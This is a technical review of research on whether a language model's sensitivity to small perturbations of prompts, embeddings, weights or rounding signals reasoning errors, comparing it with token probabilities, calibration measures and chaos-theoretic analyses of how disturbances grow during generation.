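# Sensitivity of language-model reasoning to input noise as a sign of error, compared with other uncertainty signals

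## What is perturbed, what is measured and what counts as an error

A language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so researchers have looked for error signals, which are scores that need no answer key and should be higher when the model is wrong. One candidate is sensitivity to noise. The researcher makes a small, harmless change to the question or to the numbers inside the model, runs the model again and measures how much the new run differs from the old one. The hunch is that poorly supported answers are more likely to change than well-supported ones. Studies of this hunch differ in what they change, what they measure and what they count as an error, so a result for one combination may not hold for another.

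### How a model produces an answer

Most large language models are transformers, the kind of neural network that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for the job. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers that stands for the token, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has a self-attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position by itself. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the work of layer ℓ as a plain sum:

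h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector h_ℓ is the token's hidden state at that layer. Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than overwriting it, so an early disturbance persists through later layers unless they cancel it.

At the top of the stack the model converts the last hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes this step as a multiplication by an "unembedding" matrix, followed by the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities. With logits z and a setting τ called the temperature, token i gets the probability

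p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top few tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so two runs on the same question can differ even without added noise.

The chosen token then joins the input, and the model runs again to produce the next one. If a model writes "24" in the middle of a sum where it nearly wrote "22", every later step builds on 24, so a tiny difference in one logit changes the reasoning that follows. For this reason, *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) treats generation as a dynamical system that starts from the prompt. It describes two kinds of trajectory. A horizontal trajectory follows the newest token's hidden state from one generation step to the next at a fixed layer, and a vertical one follows a single token up through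 the layers. The paper also uses the Lyapunov exponent, a measure from chaos theory of how quickly two nearby trajectories separate.

### Where noise can enter

The most natural thing to perturb is the wording of the question. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset and either swapped the characters' names or changed the format of the numbers, for instance from "60%" to "60 percent". The test is realistic because any user might type such variants. But a rewrite can change the meaning of a question, and then a changed answer is not an error. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an AI to screen 746 candidate rewrites of logical-reasoning questions. It passed 707 and rejected 18 for changing the meaning, and the rest were ungrammatical or doubtful.

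Changes in wording also have no natural unit of size. Jaca and colleagues add their noise to the embeddings so that they can fix its length in advance. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, take a similar approach with Gaussian noise, but they disturb the embeddings of both the question and the answer already written. When they let the model continue from a disturbed passage, the text stayed coherent and on topic. However, a noisy embedding matches no actual word, so nobody could type the disturbed question.

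Researchers can also change a model's activations or weights. Han and colleagues change activations by copying hidden states from the run on the original question into the run on the reworded one, layer by layer, and check whether the model recovers the right answer. They do this more to find what causes the failure than to detect errors. TokUR, which Wen and colleagues test as a rival to their own method, makes small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to imitate a family of slightly different models and see where they disagree.

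Finally, rounding is a source of unintentional noise. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how many questions the machine processes at once. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations, or about three of the set's thirty problems. In 32-bit arithmetic the variation disappeared. In their printed example, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so it chose "know"; the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have".

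*Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) explains that under greedy decoding, rounding noise changes the output only when it is large enough to close the gap between the top two tokens. Smaller noise can still change the probabilities. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares different software for running the same model and finds that log-probabilities drift even over stretches where the chosen tokens are identical. A researcher who looks only at the text would miss this instability.

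### What a study can read off

The innermost measurement is the distance between hidden states. Jaca and colleagues mainly use cosine distance,

d(x, y) = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

which is 0 when two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. They back it up with other measures because no distance is standard for these spaces. Some of the others, such as dynamic time warping, first line the two trajectories up, which helps once the runs have begun to use different words and token 50 of one no longer corresponds to token 50 of the other.

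*Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) instead uses a relative distance, the length of the shift divided by the length of the undisturbed state. By this measure, COCONUT was more sensitive than CODI, the other system in the study, at every noise level. The paper attributes this to COCONUT's shorter undisturbed states. Divergence figures from different models are therefore hard to compare, even when the formula is the same.

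Sensitivity can also be measured closer to the output, in token probabilities. Wen and colleagues keep the written answer fixed, add noise 20 times and use the variance of each token's log-probability as its sensitivity. Other studies measure changes in the output text itself. Yuan and colleagues record the position at which two runs first differ, and many studies only check whether the final answer changed.

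These measurements can disagree, because a hidden state can move a long way without changing the chosen answer. The choice depends on the decision margin, which is the gap in logit between the chosen answer and its closest rival. Suppose a toy hidden state is (2, 5) and the margin is the first number. Noise that moves the state to (2, 15) shifts it by 10 but leaves the margin at 2. A shift of only 3, to (−1, 5), makes the margin negative, so the rival becomes the chosen answer. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that two shifts of the same size, with the same growth between layers, can have different effects on the output if they point in different directions.

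### Four outcomes that go by the name of error

An example question is how much change Ana gets from 30 dollars if she buys 4 pens at 3 dollars each and 2 notebooks at 5 dollars each. The pens cost 12 dollars and the notebooks cost 10, so she gets 8 dollars in change.

The simplest kind of error is a wrong answer to the original question. A model might always work out the total, 22, but fail to subtract it from 30. It would then answer 22 under every rewording and every level of noise, and a score based on changes in the answer would miss this stable error.

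Suppose a model correctly answers 8 to the original question but answers 18 when "30 dollars" becomes "thirty dollars". This change from a right answer to a wrong one is a flip. The same score is now high. It correctly identifies the question as fragile, but it is a false alarm if used as a warning that the original answer was wrong.

A third model writes out its work: 12 for the pens, 10 for the notebooks, "12 + 10 = 24", "30 − 24 = 6". The addition is the first wrong step. The subtraction is correct given the wrong total, and the model may produce it with full confidence. A token-by-token score that peaks at "24" marks the error, but its average over the whole solution may look unremarkable because nearly everything else was stable. Wen and colleagues test for the first wrong step, and separately for what they call fragile correct steps, which are right as written but liable to come out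 wrong if the model writes them again.

The last outcome arises when researchers run a model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose the correct answer is 8, but six of ten runs end in 6 and four in 8. The majority answer is wrong, although a single run may well have been right. A high score for this question can therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on whether the researcher marks the majority answer or the single run's answer.

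Papers define "flip" differently. Han and colleagues use the strict definition above and divide by all 677 of their question pairs, which gives 45.1% for Mistral-7B. Hu and colleagues start from the questions that the model got right and find that Qwen3-32B fails on 193 of 2,394 rewrites, or about 8%. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) counts every change in correctness, including wrong answers that become right. This report uses the strict definition from here on, so every flip begins with a right answer. Predicting flips alone therefore cannot show that sensitivity finds wrong answers to the original question.

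### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually grade an error signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 and two right ones score 0.5 and 0.1, there are six pairs of a wrong answer and a right one. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except 0.2 and 0.5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Some papers, such as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), score confidence instead of error. Their AUROC is the probability that the right answer gets the higher score, so it means the same thing.

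AUROC does not depend on how common errors are. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If 50 answers in 1,000 are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 190 right ones, so most of the flagged answers are right.

Nor does AUROC depend on the numbers themselves, only on their order. Calibration is the property that concerns the numbers: of the answers to which a system gives 80% confidence, about 80% should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the shortfall. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the actual share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

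ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |share right in b − mean confidence in b|

*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) uses ten bins. The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the score penalises poor ranking as well as poor calibration.

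In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) use an example with one wrong answer and one right answer to show that good calibration and good ranking can occur without each other. If both answers get a confidence of 0.5, calibration is perfect because half of them are right, but the ranking is worthless, with an AUROC of 0.5. If the wrong answer gets 0.9 and the right one 0.99, the ranking is perfect but the confidence is far too high. The Brier score is 0.25 in the first case and about 0.41 in the second, so it is worse in the case with perfect ranking. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a pattern like the second case, with strong ranking and high ECE, for several open models. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC next to the calibration measures to guard against good calibration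 with poor ranking.

Most sensitivity scores are variances or distances, not probabilities, so ECE and the Brier score do not apply until someone converts the scores to probabilities using questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues also warn that their scores rank the steps within one solution and may not be comparable between questions. A reader can use such scores to choose which steps of a solution to check first, but may not be able to use them to decide whether the solution needs checking.

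### The question of added value

There is a theoretical reason to expect perturbation to help detect errors. Uncertainty is called aleatoric when it comes from real ambiguity or chance in the question, which would remain however good the model was, and epistemic when it comes from what the model has failed to learn. Wang and Zhang suggest that repeatedly sampling answers to the same question mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty, while changing the prompt adds information about epistemic uncertainty. This is a reasonable reading of what the methods do, but it doesn't guarantee that perturbation will expose a gap in what the model has learned. The model that always answers 22 has such a gap, and rewording the question doesn't reveal it.

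Perturbation also takes more computation than some other uncertainty signals. Token probabilities require no extra computation when the software exposes them, and asking a model how confident it is adds only a line of output. Embedding noise requires access to the model's internals and some extra computation, though this can be small. On one 8-billion-parameter model, Wen and colleagues' 20 noisy passes took 0.90 seconds, compared with 12.79 seconds to write the answer. Rewording the question and generating a new answer takes about as much computation as the original run each time. Studies therefore need to show that sensitivity improves the prediction of a specified outcome when token probabilities and the model's reported confidence are already in use.

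Wen and colleagues give an example of how sensitivity to noise might help find errors. Their model was tracking players who swap positions on a football pitch. It began one sentence with "At", to which it had given a probability of only 0.25, but "After" or "Now" would have led to the same conclusion. Earlier in the solution it had wrongly written "left" instead of "right", with a probability of 0.77. Token probability would therefore flag the harmless word and miss the mistake. Under noise, the probability of "At" barely changed, while that of "left" fell to 0.70 and that of "right" rose from 0.22 to 0.30. This is a single case, chosen to illustrate the method.

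Hu and colleagues predicted which rewrites of a question would turn Qwen3-32B's right answers wrong. The decision margin on the original question, which can be measured without any perturbation, reached an AUROC of 0.869 by itself. Adding the size of the hidden-state shift halfway through the model's layers, and how much it grew by the final layer, raised this to 0.907. The shift therefore adds some information, but the margin alone achieved most of the performance. The predicted outcome was also a changed answer, and measuring the shift and its growth requires running the model on the rewritten question through to the final layer, when one can check directly whether the answer has changed.

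## Theory: when sensitivity should and should not indicate error

### A margin, a gradient and some noise

A short calculation shows what noise could add to the decision margin. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with a margin m, and a researcher adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input embeddings. While the noise is small, the margin responds almost linearly:

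new margin ≈ m + g · ε

Here ε is the noise vector and g is the margin gradient, which lists how fast the margin changes as each coordinate changes. The product g · ε is also Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖g‖. The answer changes when the new margin drops below zero, so

P(change) ≈ Φ(−m / (σ‖g‖))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

Suppose m = 2 and σ = 0.02. If ‖g‖ is 40, the noise typically moves the margin by 0.8, and the answer changes about 0.6% of the time. If ‖g‖ is 120, the noise typically moves the margin by 2.4, and the answer changes about 20% of the time. With two options, the softmax probability depends only on the margin, so it is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%, in both cases. Noise can therefore separate two answers that the model gives with the same confidence, and it doesn't take many runs. In twenty runs, the answer would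 change at least once 99% of the time if ‖g‖ is 120 and 12% of the time if it is 40.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, derive the same formula for image classifiers and extend it to many options. They state it as the probability that the answer does not change. They also bound its error, which grows with the noise and the curvature of the decision boundary. In their tests, the softmax probability was a poor estimate of robustness to noise. In the least robust images, the object tended to be similar in colour to its background.

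The formula leaves out any shift in the average. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) argues that random, meaning-preserving changes to a prompt also push a model's internal outputs in a consistent direction. If this push lowers the margin in the stable example above by 1, the chance of a change rises from 0.6% to about 11%.

Where the noise enters also matters. At the final hidden state h, after any normalisation, the margin is (w_a − w_b) · h, where w_a and w_b are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. Its gradient with respect to h is w_a − w_b, which is the same for every question with the same two options. Noise added there can't make one "yes" look more sensitive than another with the same margin over "no". Any such difference must come from the layers between the noise and the output.

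In *Beyond Confidence*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measure how far the whole probability distribution moves when the final hidden state, h, shifts. Their score is a radius, the largest shift in h that, to a first approximation, keeps the change in probabilities within a chosen tolerance.

radius = tolerance / √(Σ_i p_i² ‖w_i − μ‖²)

Here μ is the probability-weighted average of the rows w_i. Suppose every relevant row lies at distance 1 from μ. The square root is 0.71 when the probability is spread evenly over two tokens, but only 0.10 when it is spread evenly over a hundred. A model that is evenly split among a hundred tokens therefore counts as very stable, although a tiny perturbation could change its top choice. Across 309 varied prompts, the radius had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of competing tokens and −0.40 with the margin. Among 360 high-confidence prompts,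 its correlation with the margin was +0.62. An uncertain model can thus count as stable when one measures its probabilities but sensitive when one measures its chosen answer.

### From a changed answer to a wrong one

The margin formula predicts whether noise will change the model's choice, but it does not depend on which answer is correct. Using sensitivity as an error signal therefore requires a further assumption, that the ratio m/(σ‖g‖) tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. The usual reason given is that training presents a well-known fact in many wordings, so the model stores it robustly, while a guess depends on incidental details of the prompt.

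Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, start from the premise that a well-supported answer should stay the same in a neutral context. They describe a model as a collection of simple statements that varies slightly with context. "Paris is in France" and "France is in Europe" together entail that Paris is in a European country, so that conclusion survives every context in which both statements hold. But stability tests only whether the model's own statements support an answer, and those statements can be false, so a wrong answer can also be stable. In practice, the premise holds better for some subjects than others. When Wu and colleagues put a neutral sentence in front of each question, their stability score had an average AUROC of 0.917 on arithmetic word problems and 0.597 on high-school statistics.

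*The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) formalises a related idea, that correct outputs cluster together while wrong ones scatter. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves a similar result for classifiers trained with the same recipe but different random choices. If the group of classifiers is calibrated, the rate at which two of them disagree equals their average error rate, so the error rate can be estimated without an answer key. For example, on the test questions where 80% of the classifiers choose option 1 and 20% choose option 2, calibration means that option 1 is right for 80% of the questions and option 2 for the other 20%. A randomly picked classifier is then wrong with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, and two randomly picked classifiers disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.32.

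The equality between disagreement and error depends on calibration. If option 1 is right for only half of those questions, the error rate rises to 0.5 while disagreement stays at 0.32. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) restates the theorem and bounds the gap between disagreement and error in terms of the calibration error. The equality also holds only on average, and disagreement and error differ on many individual questions.

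The same algebra applies if the "classifiers" are noisy copies of one language model. But then their calibration depends on σ, which the researcher picks. Raising σ increases disagreement without making the original answers worse.

Arithmetic poses a different problem, because a correct calculation has to be sensitive to the digits it uses. If Ana in the earlier example pays with 31 dollars instead of 30, her change should be 9 dollars instead of 8. A model that calculates the change must have a large gradient in the directions that turn one digit into another, and random embedding noise has some component in those directions. A model that answers 8 to any question about pens and notebooks doesn't require such a gradient and will look more stable.

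*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) defines the sensitivity of a function at a string of bits as the number of single-bit changes that alter its output. Parity, which is whether a string has an even number of 1s, has the highest possible sensitivity at every string. A model that computes parity correctly therefore changes its answer whenever one bit changes, while a model that always outputs "even" never changes its answer and is wrong on half of all strings.

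Transformers also tend towards insensitive functions. Kövér and colleagues prove that randomly initialised transformers almost surely have some low-sensitivity inputs once the strings are long enough. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) shows that a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must sit in a very steep minimum, where small changes to the weights sharply increase the loss. On such a task, noise in the weights could disturb a correct solution more than a wrong one that always gives the same answer. These results concern transformers that read a bit string and answer at once, so they apply only loosely to models that write out their steps.

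Changing a bit changes the correct answer, so it is not a harmless perturbation. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) separates strong perturbations, which should change a model's answer, from neutral ones, which should not. Nearly all the models tested responded to strong changes in the question, but neutral changes also often altered more than 20% of the answers. A model's reaction to a neutral rewording is therefore easier to interpret alongside its reaction to a strong change, because a model that ignores both may not be using the question at all.

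A learned misconception can also be robust to noise. Suppose the model that always answers 22 does so with a margin of 6 and a gradient of length 40. With σ = 0.02, the chance that the answer changes is Φ(−7.5), which is practically zero. A model can also give a stable answer when it doesn't know the right one, for instance if it picks option C whenever it has no information to use. Only measurement can show how common such stable errors are.

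### Noise in a chain of reasoning

The margin formula covers a single choice, but a written solution contains hundreds. If each of 100 tokens had an independent 0.6% chance of changing, the text would change in about 46% of runs, though many of those changes would only swap one harmless word for another. A theory of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, has to describe how a change affects the text that follows.

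An early paper, *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024), studied a very simple case. The prompt contains worked examples, each with an input x, an intermediate result z that is a weighted sum of the numbers in x, and a final answer y equal to z plus noise. For a new input, a transformer with one linear attention layer must predict z and then y. When it can use both x and z to predict y, a mistake in z does less damage, because x still contains the information needed to correct it.

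Cui and colleagues then added noise to the worked examples. Noise in the inputs or the intermediate results clearly raised the prediction error, while noise in the final answers hardly did. Their theorem for the final answers is slightly too strong. Their own formula implies that the error added by this noise shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples, while the theorem gives a faster rate. In their simulation, though, the curves with and without this noise nearly coincided.

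That study used deliberately planted mistakes as noise, so it shows that errors can spread, but not that a model's natural variation reveals them. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) applied the same idea to real language models by inserting arithmetic errors into their reasoning. Accuracy dropped by 56% for Gemma 3 4B and 58% for Ministral 3B, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3 235B. Insensitivity is desirable in this test because a model should ignore or correct a planted error.

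Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, put a ceiling on how far a disturbance in the question can move the end of a chain. They treat reasoning as a loop, h_k = f(h_(k−1), x), in which each step computes a new hidden state from the previous one and the question x. They assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output can change only so fast:

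‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x′)‖ ≤ γ‖h − h′‖ + C‖x − x′‖

The constant γ limits how much of an earlier disturbance survives a step. The constant C limits how much the disturbed question adds anew, since the model reads it again at every step. If γ is below 1, a disturbance δ in the question moves the state after K steps by at most

(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) ‖δ‖

where A is the largest possible ratio between the disturbance after the first step and δ.

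This ceiling falls as the number of reasoning steps K grows only if A is larger than C/(1 − γ). Every chain starts from the same state, h = 0, so the disturbance after the first step is at most C‖δ‖, and A cannot exceed C. The paper's conclusion that more steps lower the ceiling therefore doesn't follow. With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, for example, the ceiling rises from 1.5‖δ‖ after one step to 1.75‖δ‖ after two and 1.875‖δ‖ after three, approaching 2‖δ‖. A ceiling above zero allows an effect to remain but doesn't prove that one does, so the paper also hasn't shown that even an endless chain cannot remove the effect of the disturbance.

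For a simplified transformer with linear attention, Wang and colleagues also work out how γ and C depend on the model. Attention multiplies vectors by one another, so their upper bounds on both constants grow with the vectors' lengths, or norms. The longer the question's embedding and the hidden state can be, the smaller the disturbance, in absolute terms, that the theory guarantees the model can tolerate. By the relative measure that made COCONUT look sensitive, however, shorter states are more fragile. Wang and colleagues defend the absolute measure by arguing that a change in the chosen option depends on the absolute shift in the logits.

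The experiments tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on hard questions from MATH, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Each model answered each question under 11 to 29 different prompts. The researchers measured "output fluctuation" as the entropy of the answers, scaled from 0 to 1. It correlated at 0.619 with the spread of the prompts' embeddings, 0.506 with the norm of the input embedding and 0.229 with the norm of the hidden state. These correlations pool all models and datasets, so they may partly reflect differences between models. Fluctuation generally fell as chains grew longer, then levelled off within 16 steps. The trend may therefore be real, but the formula doesn't prove it, so it needs another explanation. The fitted values of γ, which range from 0.014 to 0.896, don't support the argument, because the researchers obtained them by treating the ceiling as an exact prediction.

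In the same experiments, a given level of fluctuation did not correspond to a fixed error rate. On MMLU-Pro, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 44.8% of answers right with a fluctuation of 0.292, while Qwen3-8B got 46.9% right with a fluctuation of only 0.162. More encouragingly, choosing the prompt with the smallest product of the two norms for each question matched or beat three established methods of prompt optimisation in all six comparisons. The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B on GPQA, where accuracy rose from 27.6% with the best of those methods to 32.3%, a difference of about 21 answers on 448 questions.

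### Sensitivity measured against entropy

The two answers with 88% confidence suggest that instability matters most where a model expresses little doubt. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, build a score on this idea:

S(x) = average over harmless rewrites x′ of D(p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x′))

SUA(x) = S(x) − λH(x)

D is a divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and H(x) is the entropy of the model's answer distribution for the original question. The recommended default for the weight λ is 1. A positive score means sensitivity exceeds entropy, which Hiremath and Hiremath treat as a warning. They propose that a system decline to answer when the score passes a threshold.

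With the common Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 1, the two 88% answers from the start of this section score about −0.33 and −0.04. The fragile answer correctly ranks higher. But both scores are negative, so an answer with a 20% chance of changing is still treated as having enough entropy to offset its instability.

The paper's main theorem rests on three assumptions. The expected loss can't change by more than a constant L times the divergence between two answer distributions. Higher entropy guarantees a higher minimum loss. And when a question has several interpretations, the model's answers follow the dominant one. From these the paper derives

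worst-case risk ≤ ordinary risk + L · SUA(x) + κ(x)

where "worst-case" refers to the most damaging rewrite and κ(x) is a correction for ignoring other interpretations.

"Risk" here means the expected loss if the model's own probabilities were true. A model that gives 99% to a wrong answer has a risk of 1% by this definition, so the theorem would not connect the score to actual mistakes even if its proof were sound.

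The proof is not sound. It starts from the largest divergence over all rewrites, then substitutes the smaller average without showing that the upper bound still holds. Suppose a model is certain of a correct answer, but one rewrite in a hundred makes it split its prediction evenly between two options. The worst-case risk is 0.5. The entropy and the correction are both zero and, with total variation as the divergence and L = 1, the average sensitivity is 0.005. The theorem would then imply that 0.5 is at most 0.005. The proof also reverses an inequality when it introduces λ. The assumption about entropy is also a problem. When a model gives 99% probability to the correct answer and 1% to a single alternative, the function the paper suggests puts the loss at 5% or more, but the actual loss is 1%.

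The score could still be a practical heuristic, and Hiremath and Hiremath report favourable tests. Its AUROC for predicting wrong answers was 0.741 on question answering, 0.762 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.793 on topic classification, compared with 0.658, 0.672 and 0.694 for agreement between repeated samples. But the higher figures come from a model with extra training to align its sensitivity and entropy, and the lower ones from the standard model, so the two sets of scores were not ranking the same answers. When the researchers removed both extra training terms, the AUROC on question answering fell to 0.621, the same as the standard model's. The paper names neither the models nor the datasets, so no one can repeat the tests.

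The way the score is defined also makes it miss plain ignorance. If a model spreads its probability over several answers, its entropy may be 1.0 and its sensitivity 0.3. The score is then −0.7, which is reassuring even though the answer may be a guess. The paper acknowledges this and recommends using entropy alongside the score. A confident misconception has low sensitivity and low entropy, so its score is close to zero, which the paper describes as ideal.

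## How small disturbances grow while a model reasons

When a model writes out a solution, a disturbance to the question passes through dozens of layers and often hundreds of tokens before it reaches the answer, and it may grow or die out along the way. The upper bound that Wang and colleagues derived for chains of thought limits this growth but doesn't show how large it actually is. Several other studies measure the growth, mostly with tools from chaos theory, but few check whether the answers are right.

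### The Lyapunov exponent

In a chaotic system, two trajectories that start a tiny distance d0 apart separate exponentially on average:

d(t) ≈ d0 · e^(λt)

The rate λ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. A system has one exponent for each independent direction, and the largest soon dominates how the distance between trajectories changes. Nearby trajectories separate if this exponent is positive and come together if it is negative. For example, if the starting distance is 0.0001 and the exponent is 0.1 per token, the distance doubles about every 7 tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 69 tokens.

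Formally, λ is the growth rate for an infinitely small starting distance over an infinitely long time, and neither condition holds for a language model. Normalisation keeps the hidden states within a limited range, so the distance soon levels off. In the example, the formula gives a distance of 15 after another 50 tokens, but a cosine distance can't exceed 2. Exponential growth can appear only before the distance levels off.

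The other difficulty is that tokens are discrete. If both runs choose the same token, they feed the same embedding into the next step and differ only in what they retain from earlier positions. A small enough disturbance never changes a token, so the text doesn't diverge.

Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, avoided this problem by feeding back the probability-weighted average of all token embeddings instead of one chosen token. Depending on the temperature, this loop either settles into a repeated phrase or wanders chaotically with a positive exponent. As the temperature approaches zero, the loop becomes greedy decoding with a fixed window, which has finitely many possible states, so it must eventually repeat and can't be strictly chaotic. Ordinary generation differs from both because its context keeps growing.

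In Jones's loop, the exponent predicts whether a run is reproducible. Jones ran 384 loops twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped them into batches. The text changed in 173 of the 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of the 192 repeating ones. In a common 16-bit format, though, the two runs diverged within a few steps for both kinds of loop. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) defines a related growth rate for single steps, but it estimates instability from one ordinary run without added noise.

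### Identical words, then a sudden split

Jaca and colleagues studied ordinary generation in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with greedy decoding. They added random noise of a fixed length, between 2.5 and 5 × 10^-4, to the prompt embeddings. They tracked the cosine distance between the last-layer hidden states of two runs, using a sliding window of 16 tokens to reduce fluctuations.

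In about 90% of pairs, the two runs chose identical tokens at first, and the disturbance was visible only in the hidden states. The distance between those states sometimes shrank, which gives a negative exponent. Once one token differed, each run continued from a different text, and the distance jumped to its upper level. The other pairs followed less regular patterns.

An exponential curve fits such a jump poorly. Suppose the distance stays at 0.001 for 80 tokens and then jumps to 0.5. A fit to the first 80 tokens gives an exponent of zero. The average growth rate is 0.08 per token from the start through the jump, but 0.62 if measured over only the last ten tokens through the jump. The exponent therefore depends heavily on which tokens the researcher includes.

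For this reason, Jaca and colleagues also use the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens generated until two runs first choose different tokens. It needs neither a distance measure nor a fitted curve, and a shorter time means greater sensitivity. The times varied widely between noisy runs.

The size of the disturbance in the hidden states doesn't seem to determine when two runs split. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy runs in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. On 100 GSM8K problems, the small model TinyLlama wrote different texts for 59. Late in the network, the two formats' hidden states were 1.02 apart in the runs that split and 1.14 apart in the runs that didn't. The gap between the top two tokens was 0.04 in the runs that split and 5.73 in the others. A small gap is expected at a split,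 but if large disturbances caused the splits, the hidden states should also have been further apart in the runs that split.

The timing of splits also fits better with outputs splitting at near-ties between candidate tokens than with disturbances growing smoothly. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) compares decoding one token at a time with a faster method that checks four tokens at once and therefore rounds differently. Of 150 prompts, 32% had split by token 64 and 60% by token 128, a risk of about 0.6% per token over the first 64 tokens and 0.8% over the next 64. If disturbances grew exponentially towards a fixed threshold, the splits would cluster around a typical time. However, rounding adds a new disturbance at every step, so noise added once to the prompt may behave differently.

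As long as both runs choose the same tokens, the disturbance can reach later positions only through attention. Jaca and colleagues tested this by limiting how many tokens each position could attend to, this time with noise of length 10^-4. With a window of one token, the disturbance couldn't move to a new position, and the runs never diverged. With a very small window, they diverged almost at once, because the first generated tokens depended on just a few disturbed ones. With a medium window, they never diverged, because the larger shared context kept the disturbance from changing the first generated tokens, and the disturbed prompt eventually fell outside the window, leaving only text that was identical in both runs. With a window large enough to keep the prompt included, the runs diverged, but later than with the very small window.

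In the medium case, traces of the disturbance could last for up to about 28 window lengths, because the model has 28 layers and each lets a token draw on information from one window further back. The paper describes this case as if the disturbance disappeared once the window had moved past the prompt. The experiment still shows that noise in the prompt matters only if later tokens have some route back to it.

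### Which parts of the model amplify a disturbance

Jaca and colleagues calculated Jacobians, tables of derivatives that show how an operation stretches or shrinks a small change, to find where in the network disturbances grow. The feed-forward parts could stretch a disturbance in every layer, and on average they did so in all but the first few. Attention could also stretch it in every layer, by an amount that grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Attention adds growth beyond the effect of its weight matrices because the disturbance changes how much attention each token receives. Averaging over the disturbed tokens would not add any growth by itself.

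Normalisation counteracts this growth. It removes the part of the disturbance that points along the hidden state and divides the rest by the size of the state. Since each layer only adds to the hidden state, the whole original disturbance still carries forward, including the part that normalisation removed. When Jaca and colleagues sent a small disturbance through all the layers, it grew quickly in the first ones, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last ones. Phi-4-mini-instruct, which has a different architecture, showed the same general pattern.

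Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, reported something close to the opposite for the 40-layer model Qwen2-14B. They define a quasi-Lyapunov exponent between layers m and n as

λ(m,n) = ln(|δ_n| / |δ_m|) / (n − m)

where δ_m is a small change at layer m and δ_n is the resulting difference at layer n. They add "quasi" because a true exponent describes one rule repeated indefinitely, while each layer of a model performs a different calculation and there are only a few dozen of them. The experiment used the sentence "Cats are animals". The researchers changed a single number in one token's hidden state and recorded how much every number changed in the next layer. Early layers mostly contracted the disturbance, and later ones mostly expanded it.

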